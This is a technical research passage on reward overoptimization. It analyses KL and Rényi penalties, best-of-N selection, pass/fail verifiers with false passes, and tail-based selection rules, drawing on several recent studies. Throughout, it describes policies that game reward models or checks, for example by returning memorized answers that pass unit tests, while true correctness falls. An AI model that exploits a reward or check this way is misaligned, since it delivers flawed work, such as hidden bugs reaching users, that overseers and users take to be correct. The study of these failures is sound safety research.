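The KL penalty is small when a policy starts writing the text and grows gradually as the text makes up more of its answers. Under the order-2 penalty, writing the text in only 1% of answers already incurs more than half of the total penalty. At β = 1, for the text to be worth writing in 1% of answers, it has to score 15 above average under KL but about 1,150 above average under the order-2 penalty.

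As the last row of the table shows, a policy that writes only one text has a divergence equal to that text's surprisal s, whatever the order. If that text has the highest reward, M, the policy scores M − βs on the penalized objective. The optimal policy must score at least as high, so its average reward is at least M − βs under KL and under every Rényi penalty.

Suppose the highest original score is 4, so M = 65,536 with κ = 8, and a text with that score has a surprisal of 1,000 nats. At β = 1, the optimal policy's average reward is at least 64,536. Answers with an original score below 3.9 have rewards of at most 53,520, so they can make up no more than about 8% of the policy's output. So without division by σ, the optimal policy under either kind of penalty writes almost only top-scoring texts. In that case, the better results under Rényi penalties cannot come from a better optimum. More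 likely, the high initial penalty slowed or prevented the policy's movement towards those texts within 1,500 steps.

A KL penalty with a larger coefficient might also have avoided the collapse. If the policies are exponential tilts of a Gaussian reward, the order-α divergence is exactly α times the KL divergence, so an order-10 penalty with β = 1 equals a KL penalty with β = 10. Zhang and colleagues did not vary β, so the runs with higher orders may have avoided the collapse only because they stayed closer to the initial policy.

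Their plots of reward against divergence do not settle this, because each order measures divergence on its own scale. For a given policy, a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence and can be much larger, as in the first row of the table. A fair comparison would plot the judge's score for every run against the same measure of distance. It would also need more than 16 prompts, because a few very large probability ratios can dominate a Rényi divergence, and a small sample may miss them.

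### Checking the tail and the judge

To confirm that stretching produced heavier tails, Zhang and colleagues computed an empirical moment-generating function, which is the average of e^(tr) over a sample of rewards r. At t = −0.4 in the KL run, this average was 1.80 for the original rewards and about 5.77 million for the rewards with κ = 8. In the run with the order-2 penalty, stretching increased the average by a factor of about 8 × 10¹³.

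These numbers show that some rewards were large in magnitude, but they are poor evidence of a heavy tail. An empirical moment-generating function is an average of finitely many finite numbers, so it is finite at every t even when the true one is infinite. It can also be large when the rewards don't vary at all. If every stretched reward were −39, the empirical function at t = −0.4 would also be close to 6 million.

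The sign of t is a more serious problem. When t is negative, the lowest rewards produce the largest terms, whereas catastrophic Goodhart concerns the highest rewards. The relevant average for a KL penalty has t = 1/β, which is 1 in these runs. The published values for the original rewards suggest where the large numbers came from. At t = −0.4, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 1.80 and a slope of −1.47 for its logarithm. A sample in which every reward was −1.47 would match both values. Raising −1.47 to the eighth power and keeping its sign gives −22, and −1.6 becomes −43. Moderately bad answers alone can therefore make this diagnostic enormous.

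The judge is also a weak point, because it is a reward model with errors of its own. Zhang and colleagues chose it because its developers trained it on much more data and its scores correlate better with human judgements. But the policy, the proxy and the judge all come from the Qwen family of language models, and Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from the language models they are built on. If the proxy and the judge share an error, the judge's score can rise while true utility does not, and the real decline may have begun before the measured one. The judge might also score answers too low, because a policy far from its starting point may write answers unlike anything in the judge's training data, and the judge might penalize them for being unusual. Human ratings of answers from before and after the collapse would show which error happened.

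### Rewards given directly to token sequences

The second experiment used unstretched scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a stronger reward model. This model scored the policy's output directly as a sequence of tokens, so the answers did not have to be readable. Meaningless texts can score very high under such a model. As before, a separate reward model scored the answers as ordinary text, and training did not use its scores.

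Zhang and colleagues compared the KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. Under KL, the rewards had heavier tails, and the optimized reward kept increasing with divergence while the judge's score rose and then fell. Under the Rényi penalties, the two scores tended to rise together and gradually levelled off. At order 4, the judge's score approached a plateau at high optimized reward instead of declining.

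This is better evidence than the first experiment that something like the theorem's problem can occur with a real reward model, because the high scores came from the model's own flaws. It also shows how little we can learn from sampling an ordinary policy. The same reward model's upper tails looked Gaussian in Li, Qian and Mou's samples, but those samples reached only about 8.5 nats, and training can go farther.

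However, the theorem requires a heavy tail under the base policy, and the heavy tails in this experiment are in the rewards of the trained policies. Training can create a long tail even when the base policy has none within reach. For example, a policy partway through training might write ordinary answers 98% of the time and exploit the reward model in the other 2%, scoring ten standard deviations higher. A plot of its rewards would show a long upper tail. If nearly every answer exploited the same flaw by the end of training, the tail would disappear even though the exploitation had become worse. A heavier tail under the KL penalty therefore suggests that the policy has begun to exploit the reward model, but does not by itself explain why the penalty failed to prevent this.

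The set-up also gave the policy more freedom than ordinary RLHF does. Developers normally score the text that a user would read, and a nonsensical answer has a very high surprisal under a chat model. The comparison of tails and judge scores is not enough to predict how often ordinary training would find such answers, because it does not include their surprisal under the base policy or their reward advantage relative to β.

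## Picking the best of N sampled answers

Best-of-N selection improves a language model's answers without training the model. A developer samples N answers to a prompt from the base policy, scores them with a reward model, and keeps the answer with the highest score. Answers that were not sampled have no effect on the choice. A heavy tail or a maximum reward therefore affects the result only to the extent that the N samples include answers with such high rewards, which makes best-of-N the clearest pre-asymptotic case.

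### The best of ten, a thousand and a million draws

The next table gives the average reward of the selected answer for three of the distributions used earlier. For the exponential reward, the average is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, and for the Pareto reward it is close to 1.354 · N^(1/3).

| N | Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
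| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 135 |

At N = 10, the heavy-tailed Pareto reward does no better than the light-tailed exponential one. A clear difference appears only with hundreds of draws.

A cut-off on the Pareto reward changes the best of 1,000 draws only if some draws are likely to reach it. The same condition separated soft from hard truncation.

| Cut-off | Expected draws at the cut-off | Average best reward |
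|---|---|---|
| none | – | 13.5 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 13.5 |
| 20 | 0.125 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 8 | 5.0 |

With a cut-off of a million, the optimal policy under a KL penalty at β = 1 almost always produced the top reward. Best-of-1,000 gets an average reward of 13.5 with the same rewards, because best-of-N can multiply a text's probability by at most N. The selected answer must be among the N draws, and a text with base probability q has at most an Nq chance of being among them. If the base policy produces a text once in 10¹⁸ answers, best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in 10¹⁵ runs.

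### Why the usual KL formula is only an upper bound

Researchers usually calculate the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base policy as

ln N − (N − 1)/N

Let u be the share of the base policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. If there are no ties, best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by N · u^(N−1). The formula gives the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, which is 5.9 nats for N = 1,000.

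*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that for language models the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, both for each prompt and on average over prompts. To see why, suppose every draw comes with a random number that is used to break ties. The numbered draws then have distinct ranks, so the formula is exact for them. Discarding the numbers leaves only the texts, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence.

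The formula can give a value far above the actual divergence. Suppose the base policy produces only two texts, each half the time, and one scores higher. Best-of-N returns the lower-scoring text only if all N draws produce it, which has probability 2^(−N). As N grows, the divergence therefore approaches ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and never exceeds it, while the formula grows without limit.

More generally, the divergence cannot exceed −ln m, where m is the base probability of the top score. If the base policy gives the highest-scoring answer 90% of the time, the divergence stays below 0.11 nats for every N. For long answers that each have probability far below 1/N, the formula is nearly exact.

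For a Gaussian reward, best-of-1,000 gains 3.2 standard deviations, close to the upper limit of 3.4 for any policy with the same divergence of 5.9 nats. For the Pareto reward with a cut-off of a million, it gains 12, while another policy with the same divergence could gain about 150,000. Best-of-N misses this gain because it uses only the order of the scores. It would therefore have selected the same answers with the original and the stretched scores in Zhang and colleagues' training experiment.

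### A limit on proxy reward

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on best-of-N for rewards whose tails satisfy the inequality with parameter θ given earlier. If C is a suitable measure of the reward's scale, their Theorem 5.3 limits the average gain to

C · (2^(1/θ) · [D + c]^(1/θ) + 2)

where D is the Rényi divergence of best-of-N from the base policy, at any chosen order above 1, and c depends only on that order and θ. D is at most ln N, so for large N the bound grows like (ln N)^(1/θ). With θ = 1/2, increasing N from a thousand to a million roughly quadruples it.

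Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N does not show severe catastrophic Goodhart under such rewards. Their theorem rules out unlimited proxy reward at a fixed N, but that result needs only a much weaker assumption, that the average absolute reward is finite. The largest of N rewards is at most the sum of their absolute values, so its average is at most N times the average absolute reward. This bound also covers the Pareto reward, which the theorem leaves out because the reward's best-of-N average grows faster than any power of ln N.

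When the set of possible outputs is finite, the theorem applies with any θ, but the constant C can make the bound too large to be useful. For the Pareto reward cut off at one million, an original calculation shows that the bound for N = 1,000 is at least 10,000 for every θ, while the actual gain is 12.

The theorem also doesn't cover true utility, so best-of-N could still return answers that are no better than the base policy's, or worse, even when their scores are ordinary.

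### Correct and incorrect answers compete

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies utility directly, on problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. If the base policy answers correctly with probability p, N draws contain about Np correct answers and N(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one.

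Each group's highest score rises with N, at a rate that depends on the group's upper tail. Yano and colleagues compare the gap between the two typical maxima with the amount by which the maxima vary from one sample to another. There are three possible outcomes as N grows:

- The correct maximum pulls ahead by ever more, and accuracy approaches 100%.
- The incorrect maximum pulls ahead by ever more, and accuracy approaches zero.
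- The gap stays comparable to the random variation, and accuracy settles in between.

Going from one draw to two improves accuracy exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. A reward model can meet this condition and still rank answers poorly in the upper tail of its scores, in which case accuracy rises at first and later falls as N grows. Yano and colleagues call this pattern reward hacking. Accuracy can also fall at first and then recover.

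For Gaussian scores, the maximum of N draws is roughly μ + σ · √(2 ln N), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The advantage of a higher mean stays constant while the advantage of a larger standard deviation keeps growing. If incorrect answers have a lower mean but a wider spread, they eventually win. Setting the two expressions equal gives the crossover

N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

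where c stands for correct and w for wrong. Neither distribution is heavy-tailed.

Suppose half the base policy's answers are correct. The correct answers' scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, while the incorrect answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The accuracies for this example were calculated for this report.

| N | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 30 | 87% |
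| 1,000 | 78% |
| 100,000 | 42% |
| 1,000,000 | 21% |

In the example above, the formula gives an N* of about 3,000, but accuracy peaks near N = 30, so a developer who relied on N* would sample about a hundred times too many answers. Yano and colleagues describe N* as a crossover scale and not the exact optimum, though they report good agreement with the best N in their simulations. The agreement is good when the gap in means is 1 instead of 2, since N* is then 7 and accuracy peaks near 5.

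### How quickly accuracy improves

Even when correct answers have the better upper tail, an imperfect reward model wastes many samples. With a perfect judge, best-of-N fails only if all N answers are incorrect, which has probability (1 − p)^N. Yano and colleagues show that the failure rate falls much more slowly when the judge is a reward model with Gaussian scores. If the correct answers' standard deviation is r times the incorrect answers', with r above 1, the failure rate falls roughly as

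N^(−(r² − 1))

apart from factors that change more slowly. This exponent comes from their exact derivation, and the extreme-value approximation in their main text gives 2(r − 1) instead. With equal standard deviations, the rate falls more slowly than any power of N. If the means differ by one standard deviation, going from a thousand samples to a million reduces failures only about fivefold.

When scores follow power laws, the probability that the top-scoring answer comes from the group with the smaller exponent approaches 1 as N grows. This can happen slowly. If correct answers have exponent 3 and incorrect ones exponent 4, the failure rate falls as N^(−1/3), and with p = 1/2 it is still about 15% at N = 1,000. If the two exponents are equal, accuracy converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, whatever the scales of the two distributions. For example, if both exponents are 3, p = 1/2,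 and incorrect scores are 1.5 times as large, accuracy converges to 23%. Yano and colleagues consider this intermediate outcome rare because Gaussian scores produce it only when the two distributions are identical.

These laws assume continuous score distributions. When only finitely many texts are possible, the limit as N grows again depends only on whether the top-scoring text is correct. The laws are useful while N is too small for the samples to be likely to include that text.

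The results also show that a heavy tail in the overall scores is not necessarily harmful. If the tail comes from correct answers, sampling more answers keeps improving accuracy.

### Measurements on 2,878 sets of answers

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on real reward models using a public dataset with 10,000 sampled answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models scored the answers, and the researchers simulated best-of-N by repeatedly drawing N answers from each set.

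In 70.8% of cases, the scores met the condition for eventual failure, with correct answers having the higher mean and incorrect answers the larger variance. The published means and variances for three collections of answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct roughly indicate when accuracy might fall. The N* values in the next table are this report's own calculations from rounded figures.

| Reward model | Problems | Gap in means | Standard deviation, correct | Standard deviation, incorrect | N* |
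|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO-Llama3.1-8B | MATH | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4 |
| RAMO-Llama3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 22 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 3.9 | 1.5 | 2.7 | about 120 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 7 | 7.3 | 8.6 | about 1 million |

Incorrect answers have the wider spread in all four rows, but the predicted crossover ranges from 4 samples to about a million. Knowing which group wins in the limit is therefore of little use without knowing how much the spreads differ.

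The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful. When Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model scored Pythia-12B's answers to MATH problems, 45% of the sets of scores for correct answers passed a test of fit to a Gaussian, as did 23% of the sets for incorrect answers. In the first three rows of the table, the scores for both correct and incorrect answers have longer lower tails than upper ones. Their standard deviations therefore overstate how far the upper tails reach, which makes N* too low.

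The developer cannot compute N* directly in ordinary use, because nobody has labelled the answers as correct or incorrect. Yano and colleagues fit a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores seen so far and assume the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. Their rule stops sampling once there are at least 32 answers, the Gaussian with the lower mean is wider, and the estimated N* is no larger than the number of answers already drawn. The incorrect answers had the higher mean in only 11% of cases. In 1.4% of cases they also had the smaller spread, so stopping early could prevent a correct answer from later getting the top score.

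The next table gives accuracy for four of the reward models. Hacking cases are those in which Yano and colleagues found reward hacking.

| Reward model | All cases, N = 32 | All cases, N = 8,192 | Hacking cases, N = 32 | Hacking cases, N = 8,192 | Hacking cases, N = 8,192 with the stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
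| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

In the hacking cases, accuracy fell far below its starting point, and nothing indicated that this required a heavy tail. But across all cases, accuracy was still rising at 8,192 samples for every model in the table. Most problems that meet the condition for eventual failure either fail only beyond that point or lose too little accuracy to cancel the gains on other problems.

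The stopping rule recovered only part of the lost accuracy. It more reliably reduced the number of samples, drawing 21% to 32% fewer at the largest budget while overall accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly.

### Reading the top of the ranking

Gui and colleagues ask whether best-of-N will start to do harm for a given reward model, and at what N. Their method needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. For each rank u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, they define Q(u) as the average true utility of answers at that rank. If there are no ties, the average utility of best-of-N is then

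V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

As N grows, the weights move toward the top ranks. At N = 64, about half the weight is above the 99th percentile, so a reward model can be accurate on nearly all answers and still select badly. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can turn downward only if Q does. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) does too, so a developer can stop at the first N where another sample no longer helps.

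They then connect the shape of Q to the error. Suppose true utility is bounded and the score is utility plus an independent error. As N grows, average utility approaches the maximum if the error is Gaussian, but returns to the base average if the error is heavy-tailed, such as Student's t. With an exponential tail, average utility levels off between these two values. For example, if half the answers are correct, a correct answer scores 1 higher, and the error has the tail e^(−x), accuracy levels off at 73%. The theorems of Kwa and colleagues on selecting high scores do not cover exponential tails.

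A heavy tail can matter at small N. When answers are either correct or incorrect and the error is t-distributed, the best N is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five. Knowing that the error is heavy-tailed isn't enough to predict the best N. All t-distributed errors are heavy-tailed, but in simulations up to N = 512, those with six or fewer degrees of freedom always caused a decline and those with 30 never did.

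Gui and colleagues also drop the assumption that the error has the same spread at every level of utility. If a Gaussian error is widest for the worst answers, best-of-N selects the worst answers once N is large enough. Yano and colleagues describe the same effect when incorrect answers have the wider distribution. In the simulations, this effect made best-of-N perform worse as N grew at four of six correlations between score and utility, and after the largest decline it performed worse than random selection. In one simulation where best-of-N failed, the reward model still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

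### When declines occur in real answers

In a controlled test, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems, then scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models received both question and answer, accuracy showed no statistically supported decline as N grew for any of them. When the Tulu-3 reward model received the MATH answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points by N = 256.

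The data did not establish a decline when the question was hidden but the usual chat format was kept, so the missing question cannot be the whole explanation. The change of format may have contributed. Best-of-N can therefore fail because of how a developer presents answers to the reward model, even when the answers and the model stay the same.

In the public data, six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model were code-generation failures, in which the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 points lower by N = 32. With three other reward models, selection lowered accuracy from the start, and the losses were 16.5 points for Starling-7B, 17.1 for InternLM2-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B.

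The Starling result is notable because Kwa and colleagues found a light upper tail when a Starling model of the same size scored ordinary text from Llama. The text and tasks differ, but a light tail in one setting does not guarantee that high-scoring answers are good in another.

To test their method, Gui and colleagues split the data in two. They used one half to measure the top of the ranking and choose a limit on N, and the other half to check whether the limit helped. It clearly helped in only nine of 130 tests. They scored each warning signal by how often it ranked a test where the limit helped above one where it did not, so random guessing would score 0.5.

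| Warning signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Low utility at the top of the ranking | 0.983 |
| Poor ranking of answers overall | 0.972 |
| Wide upper tail of the scores | 0.355 |

The first two signals performed too similarly to rank with so few failures. The width of the score tail did not help, which is a concern for methods such as Best-of-Tails that base their selection rule on the tail's shape. A strictly increasing change of scale can make the score tail heavier or lighter without changing which answer has the highest score.

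In the six combinations with bad top eighths, limiting N raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over always using 32 samples. A softer version of best-of-N, which sometimes selects answers below the top, gained almost as much.

### Tail class or relative spread

To compare the two dangers, suppose half the base policy's answers are correct and correct answers score 1 higher on average. The first two accuracy columns use the same error distribution for correct and incorrect answers, with scale 1. In the last column, both errors are Gaussian, with standard deviation 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect ones. The figures were calculated for this report, and the heavy-tailed values for large N are based on a formula from Gui and colleagues.

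| N | Gaussian error | Heavy-tailed error (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) | Gaussian error, wider for incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 72% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 58% | 21% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 52% | 1% |

The heavy-tailed error gradually removes the benefit of selection, but it never pushes accuracy below the base rate because it affects both groups equally. The wider Gaussian error makes best-of-1,000 much worse than picking an answer at random.

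Gui and colleagues show that, as N goes to infinity, best-of-N eventually selects an incorrect answer if the scores of incorrect answers have a heavier tail than those of correct ones, and that the spread of the scores matters only when the tails have the same shape. But a difference confined to very rare scores has an effect only when N is very large. If the reward model badly overrates one sampled answer in a million, a set of 1,000 samples will include such an answer for at most one prompt in a thousand.

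For a practical N, the relative spread of correct and incorrect scores near the top 1/N of scores therefore matters more than the tail class, which describes scores that N samples may never reach. A developer can measure this spread by checking which of the highest-scoring answers are correct.

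## Rewards with a fixed maximum

Many rewards have a low maximum by design. *DCPO* (2025) trains language models with a reward of 1 if an answer's format and result are both correct, 0 if only the format is correct, and −1 if the format is wrong. Unit tests, which check a program's output on chosen inputs, either pass or fail. Errors in such rewards can't be very large, but if an error is common, a policy can still learn to produce mostly outputs that exploit it.

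### Tilting toward answers that pass

Suppose an answer earns 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails. Some passing answers are correct (true passes) and others only fool the check (false passes). If the base policy passes with probability P, exponential tilting raises the share of passing answers to

P · e^(1/β) / (1 − P + P · e^(1/β))

as Dymetman shows. Every passing answer gets the same factor, so the ratio of true to false passes stays the same. The following original example compares a base policy that gives 10% true passes with one that gives 0.1%. Both give 1% false passes.

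| β | First policy: passing | First policy: true passes | Second policy: passing | Second policy: true passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 11% | 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 25% | 23% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 87% | 79% | 38% | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 91% | 99.6% | 9% |

Lowering β further changes almost nothing, because nearly every answer already passes. The second policy ends with a nearly perfect proxy reward and 91% false passes. Its KL divergence from the base never exceeds 4.5 nats, which is −ln 0.011.

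Whether this is a failure depends on how much harm false passes do. If a false pass is no worse than an honest failure, the second policy is still 90 times as useful as before. But a false pass can be worse, for example when a program with a hidden bug reaches users. If a true pass is worth 1, a failure 0 and a false pass −1, average utility falls from −0.009 to −0.82. This is worse than catastrophic Goodhart, in which utility only returns to its starting level, and it happens with a reward that takes just two values.

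The maximum protects against very rare errors. For scores between 0 and 1, tilting multiplies a text's probability by at most e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the base policy gives a certain kind of false pass once in a billion answers, the tilted policy gives it at most about 0.002% of the time. At β = 0.01, however, the limit is e¹⁰⁰, which is too large to be useful. The same limit applies to correct answers. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that in the extreme case where the base policy never passes, the optimal policy is the base policy itself.

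### Resampling until an answer passes

A developer can reach the small-β limit without training by sampling answers until one passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out that extra attempts cannot make a passing answer more likely to be correct. For a single prompt, accuracy therefore cannot exceed the proportion of passing answers that are correct, however many answers the developer samples.

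They tested this on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original unit tests served as the check, and programs that passed were counted as correct only if they also passed the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Weaker models had a higher share of false passes. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, even with unlimited resampling.

More attempts can also lower the average quality of returned answers, because prompts that need many attempts tend to be harder. Suppose half of a developer's prompts behave like the first policy in the table and half like the second. With one attempt per prompt, 83% of the passing answers are correct. With unlimited attempts, every prompt eventually gets a passing answer, and only 50% are correct. If a false pass does as much harm as a true pass does good, the net benefit peaks at 22 attempts and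 then falls to zero. This example is original, but Stroebl and colleagues measured the same pattern on HumanEval, where the best number of attempts was often below ten. When false passes did more harm than correct answers did good, the best choice was sometimes not to use a weak model at all.

### Why training can do worse than tilting

Some developers train on pass-or-fail rewards without a KL penalty. The objective then gives the same value to every policy that always passes, however many of its passes are false, so the training process determines the proportion of false passes.

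A calculation made for this report shows how this can go wrong. It treats true passes, false passes and failures as three possible outputs, each with its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Exact gradient ascent on the pass rate raises the score of each passing output in proportion to its current probability, so the more common kind of pass becomes even more common relative to the other. The next table starts from the second policy above.

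| Pass rate | True passes, gradient ascent | True passes, tilting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.58% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 0.35% | 8.2% |
| 99% | 0.12% | 9.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.04% | 9.1% |

Correct answers become more common until about half of all answers pass, then decline towards zero while the reward keeps rising. Starting from the first policy, the same process removes the false passes instead. Real networks share parameters among many texts, so the calculation illustrates a mechanism but does not predict how a training run will go.

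In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give general conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls during this kind of training. They also show that the information available during training is usually not enough to detect the errors. For instance, swapping the labels "true" and "false" in the example above would not change the reward curve. They propose auditing some answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training signal. In experiments that included a language model, this partial auditing reduced the accepted errors and increased correctness.

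A KL penalty helps only if the network can represent the tilted policy. Dymetman tested a small model that wrote three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three. A sequence passed if its first and last tokens matched. The model chose each token based only on the previous one, so it could not use the first token when choosing the last. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of them. The base policy restricted to passing sequences would put about half its probability on the six that mix two tokens.

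Every pass in that experiment was valid. In practice, a false pass may be easier to learn than a valid one, for example when a program returns a memorized answer instead of solving the task. Training could then favour false passes even if they were less common at the start.

### Errors that depend on utility

Theorem 4 is reassuring to developers only when the error X and the true utility V are independent. For a pass-or-fail check on answers that are either correct or incorrect, X and V are dependent if the base policy gives both kinds of answer and the check makes any errors. This is because an error of +1 requires an incorrect answer, since a correct answer with that error would score 2, and an error of −1 requires a correct answer. The same argument, which is original to this report, applies whenever utility and reward have the same maximum and some text's utility reaches it, because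 no error can raise that text's score.

A weaker kind of independence is possible and matters a great deal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error random if, once we know whether an answer is correct, the error does not depend on the question or the answer's wording. A systematic error depends on some property of the answer, such as a keyword. If a fraction ρ⁺ of incorrect answers pass and a fraction ρ⁻ of correct answers fail, random errors multiply the training signal by

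J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

As long as J is positive, a correct answer still earns more on average than an incorrect one.

Under the second policy of the pass-or-fail example, about 1% of incorrect answers pass. If the same incorrect answers pass every time, 9% of answers are correct in the small-β limit. If instead every incorrect answer has an independent 1% chance of passing each time it is checked, the error rate is the same, but every incorrect answer earns 0.01 on average and every correct answer earns 1, so 100% of answers are correct in the limit.

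Experiments support the distinction. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic tasks with controlled errors in the answer check. Systematically rejecting correct answers had effects similar to random noise, while systematically accepting incorrect ones had effects ranging from performance that levelled off too early to collapse. *Checking the Checkers* adds that a policy can exploit a systematic error only if it produces the outputs that trigger the error often enough for training to reinforce them. For this reason, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured a deployed test suite's false passes on each task before training, instead of relying on one overall error rate.

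### Overoptimization with light tails

Dependence between X and V can also keep average utility bounded when rewards are unbounded and light-tailed. In the example from Kwa and colleagues described earlier, V is a standard Gaussian, and X is Gaussian with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Their footnote gives 0 as the limit of average utility under selection for ever higher scores, but the limit appears to be 1.

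When the threshold t is very high, the probability of reaching it with V alone is roughly e^(−t²/2), which is negligible compared with the probability of reaching it through a large error. For a given V between −1 and 1, the error must exceed t − V, which has a probability of roughly e^(−(t−V)²/8). Each unit increase in V therefore multiplies the chance of selection by about e^(t/4). As t grows, nearly all the selected texts have V just below 1. Their average utility is about 0.57 at t = 10, 0.77 at t = 20 and 0.96 at t = 100.

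The correction does not affect the paper's argument, because utility stays bounded with or without it. By contrast, if the error had variance 4 for every V, average utility would be about 20 at t = 100 and would keep growing. The limit of 1 is still above the base average of 0, so the bounded case is not catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense.

Dependence between error and utility may also explain an older result. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing a language model against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower its score under a better one, which they called overoptimization (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Kwa and colleagues had found reward models that looked light-tailed, and light-tailed error that is independent of utility should not cause this decline. They concluded that error and utility were probably dependent, since a policy optimized for high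 error may activate features of the reward model that are associated with bad answers.

They also acknowledged that a stronger search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors even if the open ones did not. Neither possibility can explain the collapse that Egashira and colleagues observed with pass-or-fail checks, because no text can receive an extreme reward from such a check. Their result shows that overoptimization can occur without a heavy tail, though it doesn't settle what happened in 2023.

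### A tail index for bounded rewards

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose a selection rule that adapts to the reward tail of each prompt. They first rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Since such rewards have no tail in the usual sense, they look at the gap between an answer's reward r and the maximum, and assume that

P(1 − r ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ)

They call the distribution heavy-tailed when κ is large and light-tailed when it is small.

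To estimate κ, they sample N answers, sort the rewards from highest to lowest and compute

κ̂ = (1/K) · Σ ln[(1 − r₍K+1₎) / (1 − r₍ᵢ₎)], with i running from 1 to K

where K is about √N. This is the ordinary Hill estimator applied to 1/(1 − r), which becomes large as a reward approaches the maximum. The estimate then sets a parameter

α = 1 + κ̂ / (κ̂ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts. Finally, the method picks one of the N answers at random, with weights proportional to

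[1 + (α − 1) · r/β]^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, the weights approach e^(r/β), as in exponential tilting, and strongly favour the top scores, which Hsu and colleagues call optimistic. When α is 2, the weights are 1 + r/β and favour high scores only mildly, which they call pessimistic. The method is therefore cautious when κ̂ is large.

A large κ means that high rewards are common, while the theorem concerns rewards that are rare and extremely high. In the generalized Pareto distribution, the shape parameter ξ is −κ, so a larger κ puts a reward further from the theorem's heavy tails. For example, almost all truncated Pareto rewards with a maximum of a million are close to zero after rescaling. For a sample of 1,000 answers with such rewards, κ̂ would be about 0.000002, and with κ₀ = 0.1, the value in one of the published tests, the method would choose almost pure optimism.

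The theoretical case for the rule also has a weakness. It depends on distortion, which limits how much a reward model's error can grow when selection changes the policy. For weights w, distortion is √E[w²] / E[w], with averages taken under the base policy. The table gives original calculations for β = 0.01, another value from the published tests.

| κ | Average reward | Chance of a reward above 0.99 | Distortion, exponential weights | Distortion, linear weights |
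|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 10⁻²⁰ | 164,000 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 63% | 1.2 | 1.02 |

Exponential weights are dangerous by this measure when κ is small, because they then move the policy towards very rare answers. Hsu and colleagues conclude the opposite, using approximations that give a distortion of about 51 for κ = 0.1 and 251 for κ = 10. Those approximations hold when rewards are small compared with β, but at β = 0.01 they are not. With a finite sample, selection cannot reach such rare answers, and the distortion of ordinary best-of-N is about √(N/2) for any continuous reward, whatever κ is.

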